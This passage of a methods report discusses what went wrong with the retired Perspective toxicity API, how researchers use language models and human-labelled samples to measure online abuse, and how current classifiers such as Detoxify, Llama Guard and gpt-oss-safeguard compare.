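| Reproducibility | A citable version for every release, recorded with each result | HELM's users would have known that its rankings mixed versions |
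| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures, on which texts, and where it stops working | Political scientists would have had a warning about incivility, and everyone about the 501-character limit |
| Context | Scores that take account of the speaker, the target and earlier comments, or a notice that these are missing | Fewer false alarms for counterspeech and reclaimed slurs |
| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree | Disputed comments would have stood out from clear ones |
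| Languages | Separate published tests for each language | Users would have learned of the German fault sooner |
| Independence | Open-source code outside any company's control, and no tool that both labels training data and grades the resulting models | The tool could have outlived Jigsaw's interest in it |
| Transparency | Open model weights, training data and rating instructions, with information on the raters | Outsiders could have traced the high scores for some dialects |
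| Legitimacy | A definition agreed with the communities affected, with their disagreements kept on record | Majority votes would not have hidden the views of small groups |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits, with published repairs | Jigsaw would have had to explain the German scores |
| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions | One funder's exit would have slowed maintenance, not ended the service |

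Hartmann and colleagues think seven of the ten apply to any shared measuring tool. Of the other three, uncertainty and legitimacy matter only where people disagree about the construct, and context is specific to abuse.

Some of these requirements would have helped less than the table suggests. Users can see from a version number that the model has changed, but they can't rerun the old version unless someone has kept its weights. Jigsaw already promised something similar to the uncertainty requirement for Perspective's scores, yet they were still far too high for British election tweets. Even a score designed this way therefore needs checking on each new kind of text.

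Context is the least proven requirement. Including the previous comment helped neither Pavlopoulos and colleagues' classifiers nor Claude Haiku. Information about the speaker might help more, but collecting it reduces their privacy. For example, a tool needs data on a man's sexuality to recognise that he is gay and using a slur for himself. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements would increase the personal data held about authors, targets and raters, many of whom are among the people a leak would hurt most. They avoided this problem in their own archive by leaving out the texts, but a tool needs the texts to score conversations.

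Other organisations already meet some of the governance requirements. EleutherAI maintains a widely used program for testing language models, and its contributors raise a test's version number whenever a change would make new results incomparable with earlier ones. Meta handed Dynabench to the nonprofit consortium MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. But MLCommons has the US tax status of a trade association, so it is a better model for surviving one company's exit than for independence from industry.

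Paying for a replacement is the harder problem, because grants usually end long before a tool stops needing maintenance, and a toxicity classifier needs retesting as language changes. Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate the cost and have not built or tested a successor. They argue that the real obstacle is academic incentives, since universities and conferences reward new results and treat maintenance as a service to others. They want three scholarly associations, for computational linguistics, computing and communication research, to set up a permanent working group with its own funding. The group would maintain several tools, each for a different construct, and could take over tools that companies retire.

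There is some evidence that companies and foundations will fund shared tools. In February 2025 a coalition of them launched ROOST (Robust Online Open Safety Tools), according to Common Crawl's *Opening the Gates to Online Safety* (2025). Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* describes it as a nonprofit that gives its tools away to partners, who agree to use them and contribute code. But ROOST serves platforms that want to find and remove harmful material, and unlike researchers, they don't need to keep an old filter once they have a better one.

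The easiest step would be for Jigsaw to release its models and rating guidelines, as Hartmann and colleagues have asked. They also want the remaining data on how scores were distributed, and suggest that Jigsaw temporarily fund a successor or hand the project over. Jigsaw's closing notice mentions none of this and only points users to unnamed tools "inspired by Perspective's capabilities". As of 6 December, Jigsaw seems not to have replied publicly to the request.

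### A measure built for each study

Researchers no longer have to accept Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, because a language model can follow one they write themselves. They can define the construct they want to measure, label some posts by that definition, and choose the model and prompt that best reproduce the labels.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, did this for fans of otome games, romance games made mainly for women. They collected 620,045 posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo, including posts from two general gaming communities for comparison. They started from Jigsaw's definition but counted swearing or strong dissatisfaction in complaints about a game as toxic only if the post also insulted, threatened or harassed a person, group or character. Two annotators who had played such games for more than six years labelled 4,308 posts,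 with a kappa of 0.84. The researchers then gave four language models the same five-example prompt and compared the models with ready-made classifiers.

| Labeller | F1 on Weibo | F1 on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Perspective | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| COLD, a classifier for Chinese | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.18 | 0.09 |
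| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The researchers helped Perspective by choosing the threshold that gave it the highest F1 on these posts, 0.28 for Weibo and 0.20 for Reddit. They apparently also used these posts to choose the prompt, which helps the language models. Perspective probably scored somewhat lower because it flagged angry complaints that the added rule excludes. Supporters of tailored measures would cite this in their favor, since no general tool could have accounted for the rule.

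Human review can make such a measure more accurate. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) studied 124,757 conversations from 340 software projects. Programmers are often dismissive or condescending without being openly rude, so the researchers wrote a definition of toxicity that includes this but excludes harsh criticism of code. They ran a small open-weight model, Ministral, once on each conversation, using their own hardware. It labelled each conversation toxic or non-toxic and gave eight scores for features such as escalation and subtle criticism.

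A second program was trained on 898 human-labelled conversations to recognise combinations of scores that tend to go with a wrong label. It picked out 1,874 conversations, 1.5% of the total, for two of the researchers to read. They spent about 16 hours on this and changed 169 labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic. The final count was 946 toxic conversations, or 0.76% of the total. The two researchers saw the model's label and explanation as they read, which may have made them too ready to agree with it.

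Rahman and colleagues then checked 5,000 conversations that the program had not picked and found 11 wrong labels. They estimate that 99.9% of all the labels are correct, but accuracy means little when toxicity is this rare, so the number of missed cases is more informative. Among 4,800 conversations labelled harmless, four were toxic, which suggests about 100 missed cases in the whole collection. The procedure therefore missed about a tenth of the toxic conversations. The check found so few errors that the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 22%, but that is still a good result for 16 hours of review.

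### How much depends on the model and the prompt

The main objection to tailored measures is that the result can depend on which model the researcher chooses. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini come from the same company and got the same prompt, but on Reddit the larger model, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 0.18, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.78. Researchers therefore can't assume that the larger model is better.

The choice also affects estimates of how common toxicity is, because

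flagged share / true share = recall / precision

On Reddit, GPT-4o had a recall of 0.10 and a precision of 0.90, so it flagged about a ninth as many posts as the annotators. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini there and DeepSeek-V3 on Weibo, and each flagged about as many posts as the annotators did. They found that 22.2% of posts in the general otome community were toxic on Weibo and 3.7% on Reddit, a sixfold difference. If these error rates hold for the whole collection, using GPT-4o on both platforms would have made the comparison worse, giving about 10.6% and 0.4%, a roughly 26-fold difference. These figures are rough because the Reddit sample contains fewer than 100 toxic posts.

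Those models date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones also disagree. Yue and Vance asked several models the same question about news comments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled 27% of the comments toxic, Haiku 22%, and the older Qwen2.5 57%, compared with 7.6% for the raters. The models still differed when their flag rates were matched. When Haiku scored comments from 0 to 100 and the researchers flagged about the top 7.5%, measured toxicity rose by 0.23 points with each level of reply depth. With Gemma, an open model from Google, it fell by 0.22 points at the same flag rate, close to the raters' fall of 0.16. However, Haiku agreed with the raters slightly better than Gemma did on individual comments.

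More capable models don't necessarily solve this. Rahman and colleagues report that Nemotron-3-Super, which has 120 billion parameters, missed half of the 202 toxic conversations in an earlier GitHub dataset, although it wrongly flagged none. They also couldn't find the mistakes of the smaller model, Ministral, by checking it against a second model, Qwen, because Ministral was wrong in only about 5% of the conversations on which the two disagreed. Ministral's confidence was of little use either, because it was often high when the model was wrong.

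Switching models is a much bigger problem than running the same model again. When Yue and Vance had Haiku label a sample a second time, 2.4% of its flags changed and the trend with reply depth moved by only 0.02 points. But users of closed services may have to switch when a company retires a model. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, an online discussion among people who run forums, a user who found Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate learned that it was already several versions behind. A researcher halfway through a ten-year series can't simply upgrade as a moderator can, because the new model may score the same comments differently.

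If researchers use an open-weight model, store a copy and publish the prompt, others can repeat their study, which Perspective never allowed. But results from different studies still aren't comparable if each study uses its own definition of toxicity. Rahman and colleagues warn against comparing their 0.76% with the 0.6% that an earlier team found on GitHub for 2012 to 2018, because the methods and projects differ. Comparability hardly matters for a study of one community, but anyone who wants to know whether abuse is increasing across the internet needs something that stays the same between studies.

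### Human labels for every finding

Yue and Vance compare their approach to an election audit, in which officials confirm who won by checking a sample of paper ballots rather than by certifying the counting machines. Human labels for a sample correct the automated labeller's errors, so the finding still stands if that labeller later becomes unavailable.

The obvious objection to using human raters is the cost. The reviewers in the GitHub study read about 117 conversations an hour. At that pace, having three raters each label the same 1,000 comments would take 26 hours of work in total, and 8,000 comments would take 205. A funded team can afford either. A doctoral student could manage 1,000 with two willing colleagues, but many of the studies that Perspective made possible had no budget for raters.

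A bigger problem is that abuse is rare. If 0.8% of conversations are toxic, a random sample of 1,000 will include about eight toxic ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the share will run from about 0.35% to 1.6%. Such a sample is too small to reliably detect a change from one year to the next.

Choosing carefully which conversations to label helps a great deal. The 1,874 conversations picked by Rahman and colleagues' program included 155 toxic ones that the model had missed, whereas 1,874 random conversations would have included about 15 toxic ones in total. Because the researchers read all the picked conversations and a random sample of the others, their data also allow a corrected estimate. Adding the roughly 102 missed cases and subtracting about 27 false alarms gives 1,021 toxic conversations, or 0.82%, with a plausible range of about 0.76% to 0.94%. If they had read 6,874 random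 conversations instead, the range would have been wider, at about 0.6% to 1.0%.

Nothing similar reduces the work of labeling posts in many languages, because each language needs raters who know its slang. Labeling 1,000 posts in each of Perspective's 18 languages, with three raters per post, would take 54,000 ratings. In a language with few speakers online, a team may not find three suitable raters.

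Defenders of this approach can answer that the other two also require the expense of human labels, because without them nobody knows how often a shared tool or a prompted model is wrong in a given language. Perspective's free scores made this expense easy to overlook, and researchers who studied German ended up with doubtful findings. A team that can't afford labels can still look for patterns worth testing, but it shouldn't publish a figure for how much abuse there is.

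Classifiers are now easy to replace, so a working group like the one Hartmann and colleagues propose would probably do more good by maintaining definitions, rating instructions and freshly labelled samples in many languages than by building another classifier. Good labels are harder to replace, and no single study can make sure that other teams' raters follow the same instructions.

### The tools available in January

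| Tool | Can researchers fix the version? | Construct | Languages | Context | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Yes | Jigsaw's competition labels | 7 | None | Open code and weights, public training data |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Partly, through a dated model name | 13 fixed categories | Many; OpenAI reports gains in 40 | No separate field | Closed |
| Llama Guard | Yes, by keeping a copy | 14 hazards, or a written policy | 8 for version 3 | A prompt and a reply | Open weights |
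| ShieldGemma 1 | Yes, by keeping a copy | Four kinds of harm, set out in a policy | English | A prompt or a reply | Open weights |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Yes, by keeping a copy | Any written policy | Not stated | Whatever the user includes | Open weights |

Detoxify is the most stable of these. SourceForge (2024) lists version 0.5.2, from February 2024, which is mostly maintenance changes. The last model change listed in the project's own notes, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Detoxify*, is from October 2021. Results from different years are therefore easy to reproduce, but the models have not been updated to recognise insults that have emerged in the five years since. Detoxify covers seven languages, but not German, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, all of which Perspective covered.

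Hartmann and colleagues object that OpenAI's endpoint obscures which model it runs, because the name "omni-moderation-latest" can later refer to a different one. OpenAI's *Moderation* confirms that the company plans to keep upgrading the model and that users may have to recalibrate how they use the scores. The criticism is slightly too strong, because OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a dated model available through the same service. Researchers can record that name, but OpenAI does not promise there to keep the model running. The endpoint separates hate, which targets protected groups, from harassment, which can target anyone. This is clearer than a single toxicity score, but the endpoint's performance on the otome posts shows how much it can miss in a specialised community.

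Developers built Llama Guard and ShieldGemma for a different purpose, to check what people ask chatbots and what chatbots answer. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the latest version of Llama Guard, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor. The version 3 models output "safe" or "unsafe" and the type of hazard, according to *Llama Guard*, a guide for developers. The hazards range from violent crime to the abuse of code-running tools, so ordinary rudeness may count as safe. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* is a model for images, so researchers who study text still have to use the first ShieldGemma, which works only in English, according to AIKosh's *ShieldGemma-2b* (2025).

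The newer gpt-oss-safeguard suits research better, because it applies whatever policy the user writes and outputs its reasoning. OpenAI released it with ROOST in late 2025. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls it a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", which is true of copies that people have downloaded. However, the release includes the weights but not the training data, so outsiders would have as much trouble tracing a bias as they had with Perspective.

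Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier is both reproducible and clear about what it measures. They judged the tools by their documentation and didn't test them. They fault guard models because users rarely record the versions of their prompts, but a researcher can fix that by publishing the prompt and storing the weights. However, no downloaded model comes with evidence that it applies the written definition correctly to the posts being studied.

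Detoxify is a reasonable stopgap for continuing a series of English scores that began with Perspective, because its training labels come from Jigsaw, which built Perspective. Researchers starting a new study would do better to use an open-weight model with a written definition of what they are measuring, and to test it on a random sample of human-labelled posts from every group, language or period they compare.
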